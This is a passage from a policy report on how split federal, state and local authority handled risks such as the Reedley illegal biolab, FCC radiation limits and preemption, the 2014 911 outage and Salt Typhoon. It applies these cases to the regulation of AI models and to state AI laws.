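When Harper returned with a small group of officials, padlocks blocked most of the building. The city obtained an inspection warrant and used it on March 16, 2023. Inspectors found blood and tissue samples, about 30 refrigerators and freezers, and flammable and explosive chemicals. The fire department estimated that a fire would force at least one block to evacuate, including the police station and city hall. A worker said the mice had been genetically engineered to catch and carry the virus that causes COVID-19.

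County health officials inspected on April 21 and found that some refrigerators had failed or were failing for lack of power. State inspectors followed on May 1 and 2. They could not identify the contents of many containers, and left two freezers unexamined because of what might be inside.

By then the city had known about the laboratory for more than four months. The city had the authority to enter the building and, with a court's permission, destroy what was there, but it had no way to find out what the vials contained.

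### The samples that nobody tested

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had that expertise. Local officials told the committee that the CDC refused to speak to them and hung up on them several times. They said it responded only after they asked their congressman, Jim Costa, for help.

The committee's own dates do not quite fit this account. Its report describes months of failed attempts to reach the CDC, starting in March 2023, before anyone asked Costa for help. But in his foreword, Costa writes that he learned of the warehouse in March and mobilised federal, state and county officials within a day. The CDC arrived on May 2, less than seven weeks after the March inspection. There was a delay, but Costa's call may have been less decisive than the report suggests.

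CDC staff stayed for three days and, relying entirely on the vials' labels, listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and dengue. They tested none of the vials, including the many that had no label or a coded one, even after local officials offered to pay the whole cost.

In an email the committee obtained, CDC officials wrote that they "don't see an urgent need to test samples at the moment". They explained that most of the material they could identify was either outside their authority over select agents or not a serious threat to public health. This reasoning is circular for the vials they could not identify, because the CDC's legal authority depended on whether those vials contained a select agent, and only a test could have shown that. The CDC nevertheless reported "no evidence" of select agents on the site.

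The city then had to destroy everything under a court order. During the work in July, local officials and contractors reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola" with sealed silver bags inside. Nobody tested these either. The label is weak evidence, and the committee could not explain how or why such a laboratory would have got the Ebola virus. But the contractors removed 448 gallons of medical and biological waste, so nobody can now establish what was in it.

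The CDC rejected the committee's criticism. An official told Newsweek that the report wrongly claimed the agency had ignored local requests for help and falsely implied that the CDC could "unilaterally investigate or seize samples" from the building. The committee replied that the city's request and a court order had given the CDC all the authority it needed.

The CDC's legal argument partly answers the charge that it arrived late, since it may need an invitation to enter a private building. The argument does not explain why the CDC refused to test. By May, the CDC was inside the building, local officials were asking for tests, and the committee could find no law against testing. The evidence about the phone calls is mostly the word of local officials against that of the CDC.

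The committee also had political reasons to emphasise the Chinese connection. Its senior Democrat called the report a serious effort but warned against "problematic narratives" online about the case. The report concludes that, apart from the supposed Ebola samples, the labelled microbes were inconsistent with a bioweapons program.

The Reedley case is an unusually clear example of a government having to explain why it did not act. A congressional committee obtained the CDC's emails, questioned its reasons and published a judgement. But the samples were already gone by then, and although the committee could embarrass the CDC, it could not recover the missing information.

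### Fraud convictions and a second site

Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that, after a two-week trial in May 2026, a court found him guilty of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests, and lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said she was surprised that none of the convictions concerned the microbes.

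Prosecutors may not have brought charges over the pathogens at the Reedley laboratory because federal law does not forbid a private company from keeping most of them. Another possible reason is that they would have struggled to prove what was in the untested vials. However, a congressional committee found evidence that the laboratory had imported infectious material without the required permit, so at least one existing law may have applied.

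The sentencing has been delayed repeatedly. In October, KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that the court had set November 16 for Zhu's request for a new trial and December 14 for his sentencing on the 12 counts.

In early 2026, authorities in Las Vegas searched a house they believed Zhu owned. They examined several refrigerators and a freezer containing vials, along with containers of unknown liquids. If the material was already there in 2023, city, state and federal officials had not found it in three years of attention to the case.

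Even the cleanup in Reedley took until late 2026. The city had disposed of the biological material in 2023, but pallets of illegal pregnancy and COVID-19 tests stayed in the warehouse because, Zieba said, the state had to destroy them. State health officials went in to remove them on November 9, after a court gave permission, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

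### A missing law or divided authority?

The Reedley case has two parts with different causes. Before December 2022, apparently no government knew that the laboratory existed. Afterwards, several governments knew, but none established how dangerous it was.

Officials knew little about the laboratory before its discovery mostly because of gaps in the law, and a single national government with the same laws would have known just as little. Accredited American laboratories had sold Zhu's companies many of the microbes. Unless a microbe was a select agent, federal law did not require the seller to check the buyer's identity or keep a record of the sale. By contrast, the committee notes, buyers of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine ingredient used to make methamphetamine, must show photo identification.

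Zhu's concealment also contributed. The laboratory had no state licence and had not registered as a producer of medical waste, so it was already breaking rules that might have revealed it. A permit system like Cambridge's would have covered Zhu's work, since the labels listed tuberculosis and recombinant bacteria, but he is unlikely to have applied for one.

Such a system would have helped more once Harper was inside. In Cambridge, an officer who found an unlicensed laboratory could have called a city committee that regularly inspects laboratories, and the health commissioner could have closed it the same day. In Reedley, three months passed between the discovery and the warrant. Cambridge pays for its expertise partly by charging the laboratories, which a farming town without a biotechnology industry could not do.

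Divided authority more plausibly explains what went wrong after the discovery. City, county, state and federal officials each examined the site, but the only officials who urgently wanted the vials tested could not order the CDC to test them. The committee acknowledges that the CDC normally works through state agencies, which adds a step between a city's warning and federal help. In a country with one government, the local inspector and the national laboratory could have reported to the same minister, who could have ordered the tests.

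A single government might still have failed. The FBI and the CDC are both federal, yet the FBI closed its inquiry more than two months before CDC staff entered the building. The inspectors also found hundreds of boxes of faulty medical devices under an FDA embargo, so the FDA, a third federal agency, may have known about the company's products without knowing about its microbes. A unitary state would probably also have a separate police force, health agency and medical products regulator. Each could see its own part of the problem and leave the rest to the others, much as Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons predicts.

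The decision not to test was also a matter of judgement. CDC officials looked at the labels and decided that the risk was low, and officials of a unified health service might have done the same. But the division of responsibility clearly left the city with no regular way to challenge that decision. The city had to rely on a congressman's influence, and a town with a less interested representative might have got no visit.

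The Reedley case therefore supports a limited argument against divided authority. A single government would probably not have found the laboratory any sooner, but it might have had the samples tested before anyone destroyed them.

### Proposed repairs

Representatives David Valadao, Costa and Kevin Kiley reintroduced the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act in 2025 to deal with both problems. According to the Office of Rep. David Valadao's *Valadao, Costa, Kiley Reintroduce Bill to Address Gaps in Federal Law* (2025), the bill would make suppliers of highly pathogenic agents record every transfer, including who the buyer is and what the material is for. Suppliers would have to keep the records for at least three years and let federal officials review them.

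The bill would address the blind spot most directly, because it obtains information from suppliers and does not depend on a secret laboratory to report itself. But officials might not use their power to review the logbooks, and a buyer who gave a false name and a plausible purpose might go unnoticed unless someone compared the records or checked the address. The bill would also have to define "highly pathogenic" broadly enough to include the kinds of microbes Zhu bought.

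The bill would also create a federal biosafety team as a single point of contact for state, local and tribal governments that find a suspicious laboratory, so Harper would have had one number to call. The team would need the power to order tests, or at least a duty to explain any refusal to test, because the CDC eventually came to Reedley but left without testing anything.

The third main measure is a study of whether to create a national database of high-containment laboratories that state and local officials could consult. Illegal laboratories would not be in it, but an officer who found freezers full of vials at an unlisted address would have a strong reason to raise the alarm. Berke similarly proposes a central federal record of work with dangerous microbes that communities could use to plan their own precautions. Such records might also help thieves, which is why Boston keeps the type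 and location of dangerous microbes separate from the rest of a permit file.

None of these measures would settle which federal agency is in charge. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has asked Congress to designate or create a lead agency to set biosecurity practices across the federal government. Some communities have acted on their own, including nearby Fresno, where the city council gave initial approval to a laboratory transparency ordinance in August 2023.

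California's AB 1864 concerns a different point in the supply chain, gene synthesis, where companies make DNA to order. A customer could try to assemble a dangerous virus from ordered DNA without buying a sample of the virus. Synthesis companies can guard against this by comparing orders with the genes of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. The federal government has issued a framework for such screening, but the Congressional Research Service lists no general biosafety statute requiring every private company to follow it.

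Controls on gene synthesis would probably not have stopped Zhu, who bought existing microbes from other laboratories. They matter more for a future in which people with less training can design and build microbes. If only a state regulates gene synthesis, a customer might evade the law by ordering from a company that the state cannot easily regulate. Oates's guideline would assign this kind of spillover to a national government.

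### AI that assists biology

AI could make it easier to use a laboratory like Zhu's for more dangerous work. The Trump administration warned in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

The July 2026 policy mostly leaves this risk to monitoring. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new forms of a microbe, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create the microbe. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology, but the policy gives the group no power to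 stop anything.

Treating design and building differently is reasonable in one respect, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But federal biology officials may hear about a dangerous design only when someone with federal funding proposes to make it. If a private group used a commercial AI model and its own money, the policy would cover neither the design nor the building.

Suppose such a group asked a model for help with a virus, ordered DNA, bought equipment and rented a warehouse. The AI company might see suspicious questions, the DNA supplier an unusual order, and a city inspector more freezers than expected. Each clue might have an innocent explanation, and only someone who saw them together would recognise the danger. Reedley shows how easily officials can miss the danger even when the evidence is physical and in one place.

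The case also suggests that some of the best safeguards against AI-assisted biology have little to do with AI. Suppliers' records and laboratory inspections make overlapping oversight more reliable because they do not depend on what a developer reports about its model. If a developer's tests missed a model's ability to help make a pathogen, a DNA supplier or a local inspector could still notice someone trying to make one.

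The comparison with laboratories is weaker for AI models themselves. Zhu's laboratory was dangerous partly because nobody knew it was there. The leading AI developers are well-known companies, but officials lack knowledge of what their models can do. The comparison fits better for people who run downloadable models privately, since they may be unknown to any government.

A laboratory's danger also starts in one place, so Reedley could lock the warehouse and destroy the vials. Closing a data center does nothing about copies of a model that are already elsewhere. And while biologists can usually identify a known microbe in a vial, a model that shows no dangerous ability in a test may show it when given better instructions or tools.

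Cambridge also had an existing safety standard to use. It could write the NIH's guidelines into its own law and apply them to companies outside the NIH's authority. A state that wanted to do the same for AI would need a published federal standard to copy, and as of September 2026 the White House had not released its testing framework for AI models.

Cambridge and San Carlos also remain free to refuse laboratories they consider too dangerous, partly because Congress has never passed an overarching biosafety law that might override their rules. Local governments lack that freedom with some other technologies.

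## Telecom law: what happened when local governments were barred from judging a risk

Since 1996, federal law has barred local governments from refusing a mobile phone mast over radio emissions that are within a federal limit. A city council can listen to residents who fear radiation but can't act on their concerns. This arrangement depends on the responsible federal agency keeping the limit under review, and 30 years of records show how well it has done so.

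### Federal, state and local roles

The Communications Act of 1934 gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authority over interstate and international communications and left intrastate service to the states. Most states regulate telephone companies through a public utility commission. Cities and counties control streets and zoning.

The FCC and the states often regulate the same equipment, since one wire can carry both local and long-distance calls. In the 1980s the FCC tried to make state commissions follow its method of writing off the cost of telephone equipment, and the choice of method affected local rates. The Supreme Court stopped it in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), because Congress had reserved local rates for the states and a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it.

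Congress has since moved the boundary several times. In 1993 it barred states from regulating mobile companies' prices or entry into the market, but let them regulate other terms of service.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition. Section 253 overrides any state or local requirement that prohibits, or has the effect of prohibiting, a company from providing telecommunications. *Build America* (2026), a set of rules proposed by the FCC, describes the exceptions. States may still protect public safety and consumers if their rules are necessary and treat competitors alike. Local governments may manage their streets and charge companies fairly for using them. If a state or local rule violates the section, the FCC must preempt it after inviting public comment.

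Section 332(c)(7) lets localities keep their zoning authority over mobile masts, but the FCC lists several limits on it. Localities may not favour one provider over a similar one or shut out mobile service altogether. They must decide within a reasonable time and support any refusal with written evidence.

The emissions clause is stricter. It bars state and local governments from regulating the placement, construction or modification of these facilities "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if the facilities comply with the FCC's rules (quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, 2022). Courts and officials have read "environmental effects" to include health effects.

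| What a local government might want to do | Does federal law allow it for mobile masts? |
|---|---|
| Refuse a mast because of its height, appearance or location | Usually, with written evidence, unless the refusal effectively prohibits service |
| Ask for proof that emissions meet the FCC limit | Yes |
| Set a stricter emissions limit | No |
| Refuse a mast within the FCC limit because residents fear radiation | No |
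| Suspend all applications while it studies the matter | No, under an FCC order of 2018 |

According to the City of Chino Hills' *Can the City regulate radio frequency emission levels from wireless antennas?*, the southern California city requires every applicant to show that its site meets the federal standard. The city can therefore find that a mast exceeds the limit, but it cannot decide whether the limit is right.

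There are good arguments for this division. Radio waves affect the body in the same way in every town, and few councils employ anyone who can assess the research. A mobile network also needs masts in most places, so one town's refusal can interrupt service for people passing through. But any harm from a mast's emissions would fall mostly on people living near it, which is a reason for local control under Oates's guideline. The case for a national limit therefore rests on expertise and on the reach of the network.

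The clause also affects what officials are willing to say. The FCC interprets it to cover decisions based "directly or indirectly" on emissions, so a council member who is worried about radiation has a reason to talk about how a tower would spoil the view instead. A court may then have to decide whether that objection was a pretext. Officials who cannot safely give their real reasons are harder to hold to account, since accountability in Bovens's sense starts with an explanation.

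### The radiation limits and the court

The FCC last updated its exposure limits in 1996. Opponents challenged them, but in 2000 a federal appeals court in New York upheld both the limits and the bar on local health judgements (Honigman, *Local Governments Cannot Regulate Environmental Effects of Cellular Telephone Towers*). In 2012 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FCC reassess its limits for mobile phones.

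The FCC opened an inquiry in March 2013. Its reasons, according to Law Street Media's *D.C. Circuit Remands Radiofrequency Radiation Order to FCC*, were the spread of wireless devices and the research published since 1996. It closed the inquiry in December 2019 without changing anything. The campaign group Environmental Health Trust and others asked the courts to review that decision.

In August 2021 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled partly in their favour, with one judge partly dissenting. It held that the FCC had not given a reasoned explanation for keeping the limits. The FCC had relied on FDA statements that gave conclusions without explaining them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Divided D.C. Circuit Remands FCC Retention of 1996 RF Limits* (2021). The headnotes to the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Health Trust v Federal Communications Commission*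 (2021) list issues the FCC had failed to address properly, including effects on children, long-term exposure, newer technology and harm to the environment.

The judges considered whether the FCC had adequately explained its decision, and did not decide whether the science showed harm. They accepted the FCC's response to the evidence about cancer and rejected the claim that it should have prepared an environmental impact statement. They sent the decision back to the FCC for a better explanation, but left the limits in place and set no deadline.

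The bar on local refusals therefore stayed in force too, so councils still could not make their own judgement of the risk. For at least a year and a half before the ruling, they had to approve masts based on a federal judgement that the court found inadequately explained.

Residents had few other ways to object. A group in Santa Fe, New Mexico, petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that city councils may not consider testimony about radiation when reviewing applications and that its members had no other remedy (Santa Fe Alliance, 2021). The federal government opposed the petition, and the Court declined to hear the case.

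Congress had given one federal agency, the FCC, the final word on the limits, so divided authority did not cause this failure. The FCC took 23 years to complete a review that did not satisfy the court. If any division mattered, it was the one between the FCC and the FDA, which has more medical expertise, and a country with a single government could easily have the same two agencies.

Whether local control would have been better is much less certain. If the 1996 limits are safe, the clause may have harmed nobody's health while preventing thousands of councils from blocking masts out of unfounded fear. But it also removed a second opinion, the kind of redundancy that Landau valued. The court partly replaced that second opinion, though only after private groups sued, and it could judge the FCC's reasoning but not the risk.

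Congress could have kept a national limit and still given the FCC a reason to review it. For example, the bar on stricter local rules could have lapsed if the agency did not reassess the evidence every ten years. A similar deadline would have to be much shorter for AI. A federal law could protect any model that passed an official test from stricter state rules, but a year later models might have abilities that the test misses.

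### Small cells and *City of Portland*

Mobile companies increasingly use small cells, compact antennas that they attach to street lights and utility poles. A city may receive hundreds of applications for them, so the FCC set out in 2018 to limit how long local governments could take to decide and how much they could charge.

The Federal Communications Commission issued two orders. The first declared that section 253 bars moratoriums on telecommunications permits, including informal ones in which officials let applications sit. Data centers have no such protection in federal law, which is why so many counties have been able to pause them. The second gave cities 60 days to review a small cell on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. It also tied fees to a city's costs and limited the rules cities could impose on appearance.

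Cities challenged both orders. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld nearly everything in them. It struck down two of the FCC's three conditions for local rules on appearance: that they be no more burdensome than the rules for other infrastructure, and that they be objective and published in advance. The rules must still be reasonable. One judge dissented on fees because he thought the FCC had not shown that every charge above cost would keep a company from providing service.

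Montgomery County, Maryland, had raised a different and sensible objection, that the FCC should have finished its radiation review before speeding up the installation of antennas near people's homes. The Ninth Circuit dismissed this objection as moot because the FCC had closed the review in the meantime, and no court ever ruled on it. A year later, the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had closed the review without an adequate explanation.

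In June 2026 the FCC proposed similar rules for cables. If a local government did not act on an application within 120 days, the FCC would presume that it had unlawfully prohibited service. The FCC's evidence shows how much local practice varies. Leawood, Kansas, handles complete applications in one or two business days. In Los Angeles, a permit for underground fibre takes nine months on average, according to a company that builds such networks. T-Mobile described an Ohio city where 70 people in 13 departments review a single application.

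Some of the delay may be the companies' own fault. When the provider Intrepid complained about a Minnesota city, local authorities replied that Intrepid had taken months to complete its application properly. The FCC removed a proposal that would have allowed a longer review if a government showed a legitimate need for one, and instead asked whether a complex project or an incomplete application might justify the extra time (Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way*, 2026).

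Deadlines make local governments easier to hold to account because applicants know when they can complain. But deadlines also make it risky for officials to raise a question that might take longer to answer than the deadline allows. That is a minor problem when the application is for a cable under a street, but it would be more serious if a county wanted an outside review of a data center's security.

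### *Mozilla v. FCC*: no preemption without authority

The FCC's power to preempt states on masts and cables comes from the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The FCC has also tried to preempt states in a field where it had just given up most of its own authority.

In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which gave it the authority to enforce net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In December 2017 a new majority reversed the classification and repealed most of the net neutrality rules. It also prohibited states from adopting the repealed rules or stricter ones.

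The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) but voted two to one to strike down the general ban on state rules. The majority reasoned that the FCC cannot preempt state rules where it has no authority to regulate. The FCC had decided that Congress had not put broadband under its main regulatory powers, so it could not use those powers to keep the states out.

Congress had let the FCC decide whether broadband should be heavily or lightly regulated. The dissenting judge, Stephen Williams, thought a decision in favour of light regulation was pointless if all fifty states could impose heavy regulation. The majority left some room for this concern, since the FCC or a company could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with a particular federal one.

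Local governments also supplied a fact that the FCC had neglected. During a wildfire in 2018, Verizon had slowed the data connection of firefighters from Santa Clara County, California, one of the governments that sued. The court ordered the FCC to consider how its repeal affected public safety.

California had passed its own net neutrality law by then. In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit, following similar reasoning, refused to block it.

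*Mozilla* limits only agencies. Congress could still have enacted the moratorium on state AI laws that it turned down in 2025.

### The FCC and state AI laws

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. The FCC first asked about state AI laws in two documents that September. In one, on cables, it invited comment on state and local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI". In the other, on mobile networks, it raised the idea that such laws might be an "effective prohibition" on wireless companies that use AI to provide their service.

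INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for network companies, urged the FCC to preempt state AI laws under section 253 when they effectively prohibit a telecommunications service. It also wanted section 253 to protect fibre carrying both AI traffic and telephone calls.

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia argued in their *Reply Comments* (2025) that the FCC's question about AI laws went far beyond the agency's authority. The signatories included Utah and Tennessee, both under Republican governors, so the dispute was not purely partisan. A month later, 19 states made the same argument about mobile networks in their attorneys general's *Reply Comments* (2026).

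By then the White House had proposed a broader step in its December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, which directed the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, announced the next day that the agency would open a proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

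The order scheduled this step by the FCC for 90 days after the Commerce Department identified the state laws that the administration considered too onerous. Commerce's list was due on March 11, 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that it had not appeared.

No FCC standard seems to have followed by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. None of the four main rules the FCC proposed in June concerns AI models. The FCC has therefore not overridden state disclosure laws.

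The FCC has been willing to preempt states on telephone matters. In October 2026 it was circulating an order, requested by AT&T, that would override California's rules on retiring copper telephone lines (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules*).

AI models are a harder subject for the FCC, and *Mozilla* helps to explain why. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and has some authority over AI within that field. In 2024, for example, it ruled that the federal restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. But a company that trains a model is not a telephone company, and no statute clearly authorises the FCC to make it disclose its safety tests. Only Congress can grant that authority, so an executive order would not be enough.

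*Mozilla* would not settle the dispute by itself, because the FCC had declined to regulate in that case, and by issuing a disclosure standard it would be claiming a power to regulate. A court would first have to decide whether the Communications Act gives the FCC that power over AI developers. If it does, the FCC could probably preempt state laws that conflict with its standard. Otherwise, both the standard and the preemption would fail.

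Section 253 looks like a narrow alternative. It might apply if a state AI law effectively stopped a telephone company from running its network. A law that makes an AI developer publish a safety framework is unlikely to have that effect.

It is also unclear whether the FCC may use section 253 to issue general rules. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026), Gomez points out that the section lets the FCC preempt a specific state or local requirement once it has found a violation, which suggests that it must proceed case by case. She supported the June proposal as a basis for comment, but questioned whether it would survive in court. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

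If the FCC did acquire this power, the history of its radiation limits would be a reason for caution. Its staff know radio and telephone networks, so it would probably rely on another agency or on the developers to judge what a model can do. A state with its own evidence of danger might then be unable to require more than the federal standard, even if that standard were old.

### The 911 outage of April 2014

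Local governments run most of the roughly 6,000 emergency call centres in the United States. In 2014 Intrado, a contractor for telephone companies including CenturyLink and Verizon, routed calls to many of these centres from a facility in Englewood, Colorado.

According to the FCC's October 2014 report on the outage, Intrado's software used a counter to number each call, and someone had set the counter's maximum at 40 million. The counter reached that maximum just before midnight Pacific time on April 9, so the software could not assign more numbers and stopped forwarding calls. The system generated an alarm but ranked it as minor, and staff did not notice it. Service returned after engineers moved the traffic to a second facility, in Miami.

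The fault cut off more than 80 call centres in seven states, from Washington to Florida, for up to six hours. More than 11 million people lived in the affected areas, and over 6,600 emergency calls failed. A woman in Seattle dialled 911 at least 37 times while a stranger tried to break into her home.

Each call centre could see only its own part of the problem. A dispatcher whose phone did not ring at two in the morning might have thought it was a quiet night, and one who suspected a fault had no reason to connect it with a lack of calls in a county 2,000 miles away. Washington's regulator supervised CenturyLink's service in the state, but the software that failed was in Colorado and belonged to a contractor.

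The FCC had national authority, but it had adopted reliability rules for 911 networks only four months earlier, and companies did not yet have to certify that they complied. Telephone companies already sent the FCC confidential reports of large outages, but state officials could not read them. California's utility commission had asked for access in 2009, and the FCC did not agree to open the system to state agencies until 2021. In 2022 it required companies to warn affected call centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage.

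Divided authority made it harder for officials to see the extent of the outage, though it did not cause the software error. A national emergency service could have bought the same software, but by monitoring call volumes it could have seen them collapse in seven states at once. The remedies of 2021 and 2022 gave state and local officials information that companies or the FCC already held, without changing who had authority.

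Regulators at both levels held the companies to account afterwards. CenturyLink agreed to pay the FCC $16 million, Verizon $3.4 million and Intrado $1.4 million. Washington's utility commission imposed a further penalty of about $2.9 million on CenturyLink. Both regulators acted, although Buzbee's theory might suggest that each would leave the matter to the other. By then the failure was public, the victims were identifiable and the cause was known, so the regulators had little reason to wait.

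An AI model that many hospitals or public agencies use could fail in much the same way. Each user might see only a few odd results, so nobody would notice the pattern. The 911 case suggests that there should be a duty to report such failures to one body, which should then tell everyone affected.

### Salt Typhoon

In the fall of 2024, Americans learned that hackers working for the Chinese government, a group security researchers call Salt Typhoon, had broken into major US telephone networks. By December the White House had counted nine affected US companies. News reports said the hackers had obtained records of who called whom for more than a million people and had listened to the calls of a much smaller number. They had also reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had affected at least 200 US organisations and reached some 80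 countries.

Authority over this risk was mostly federal. The FBI and the intelligence agencies are responsible for countering foreign espionage, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises companies on defence, and the FCC regulates the carriers. A 1994 law requires carriers to prevent anyone from using their wiretap systems without lawful authorisation, but for 30 years the FCC had not turned that duty into detailed security standards for their networks. CISA and the FBI could investigate and advise, but could not order a carrier to replace an insecure router.

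CISA's director later said that its staff had first detected the group on federal networks, before learning that it had attacked telephone companies. The government therefore had a source of information independent of the carriers' reports, but it found the hackers only after they had broken in.

In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that the 1994 law requires carriers to secure their networks, and proposed that they certify each year that they have a security plan. In November 2025, a new majority voted two to one to withdraw the ruling. Carr argued that the ruling had misread the law and that carriers had voluntarily agreed to strengthen their defences. Gomez dissented, arguing that voluntary promises would not prevent another intrusion.

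The Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into the intrusions also stopped in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, a mix of officials and outside experts. Congressional committees could still hold hearings, but the body best placed to question the agencies and carriers together no longer existed.

This gap had very little to do with the division between federal and state governments. The national government held nearly all the relevant power but spread it over several agencies, and the one that could have written binding rules chose to rely on voluntary action. State commissions could hardly have made up for that, since much of the evidence was classified and the hackers moved through networks that cross every state line. States were also among the possible victims. According to a Homeland Security memo, Salt Typhoon spent nine months of 2024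 inside the network of one state's Army National Guard and collected data that the Guard exchanged with its counterparts in every other state.

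## How Congress divided authority over earlier technologies

Congress has divided authority over many technologies besides telecom, and both sides in the dispute over state AI laws appeal to that history. It shows how particular divisions worked in practice and how long people took to notice when one failed, though it cannot prove which division would suit AI.

The results depend heavily on the choice of cases. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers technologies from aviation to genetically modified food but gives no rule for choosing them. Four of its cases are especially useful to compare because Congress left the states a different role in each.

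| Technology | What the federal government controls | What the states kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | Standards for new vehicles | California may set stricter standards with federal permission, and other states may copy them |
| Nuclear power | Radiation safety | Whether to build a plant, land use and electricity rates |
| Airlines after 1978 | Flight safety | Airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage, among other matters, but no say over fares or routes |
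| Nutrition labels | What the label must contain | Enforcement of the federal rules |

### Why Congress preempts state law

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies mainly for three reasons, most commonly to prevent conflicting state rules from splitting a national market. In the early 1960s California set the country's first limits on car exhaust. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only after states such as New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules.

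Congress has also acted to stop one state from setting policy for everyone. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, though most experts thought such food posed no extra risk. About half the states were considering similar labels. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard.

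The remaining motive is to use federal expertise. Thousands of scientists work at the FDA, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear site. Few states could match either. However, critics of concentrating expertise this way accuse both agencies of slowing innovation more than safety requires.

Congress has seldom preempted state law without replacing it with a federal rule, and it has rarely taken over a whole policy area. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that major preemption laws usually had support from both parties. These laws became possible when companies feared a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one.

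In September 2025 they judged that state rules on AI development could conflict but mostly did not yet. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of general-purpose models, which companies sell nationwide and which raise national security risks. They thought states were better placed to regulate AI in fields such as housing and insurance, where state governments already know the local market.

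### Dividing authority step by step

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argues that the United States has only ever settled authority over important technologies gradually. Electricity is one of his examples. Early power stations could serve customers only a few miles away, so cities regulated them. States began to take over in 1907, as power travelled further. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on sales across state lines, Congress gave a federal agency authority over wholesale sales between states and left retail sales to the states. Lawmakers could not have planned this division in the 1880s, because the grid did not yet exist.

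One of the four recommendations Bullock draws from this history is that preemption should be about as broad as the federal rules that come with it. If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety information and protect whistleblowers, it could displace state laws on those two subjects, but not state laws on self-driving cars. Bullock also recommends that Congress preempt only fairly narrow kinds of law that it already understands.

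He accepts that Congress may sometimes want neither level of government to regulate, but thinks it should decide this deliberately and for a well-defined subject. He also thinks preemption should leave room for later changes, for example by expiring after a short period.

Under his first recommendation, states would keep their power over a risk until a federal rule covered it. This would prevent many accountability gaps, but only if a federal agency had the staff to enforce the rule.

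### The failed moratorium of 2025

Bullock was writing partly in response to the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. For ten years, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models and automated decision systems, with a few exceptions. The ban would also have covered cities and counties, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

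Supporters in the Senate shortened the ban to five years, called it a "temporary pause" and tied it to federal broadband money. Opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the measure.

Senators were less united than the vote count suggests, although Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium. Ted Cruz voted to remove the measure even though he had championed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who co-sponsored the amendment, said that "we can't block states" until Congress passes its own protections, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. She was objecting to preemption without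 a federal rule, which a senator could do while favouring preemption in general. By November, Republicans in Congress were trying to attach a new preemption measure to a defence bill.

The moratorium's supporters mostly promised that federal rules would come later. Bullock thinks passing the moratorium first would have made those rules less likely, because Congress would already have given away what it could trade for them. The moratorium would also have ended the state experiments that Congress could learn from.

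Lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution would have allowed Congress to enact the ban. Fu and Phillips-Robins read a Supreme Court decision to mean that Congress may bar states from regulating a field only if it also regulates private companies in that field. Riggs argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that a moratorium would be constitutional.

### Vehicle emissions: two regulators and one kind of test

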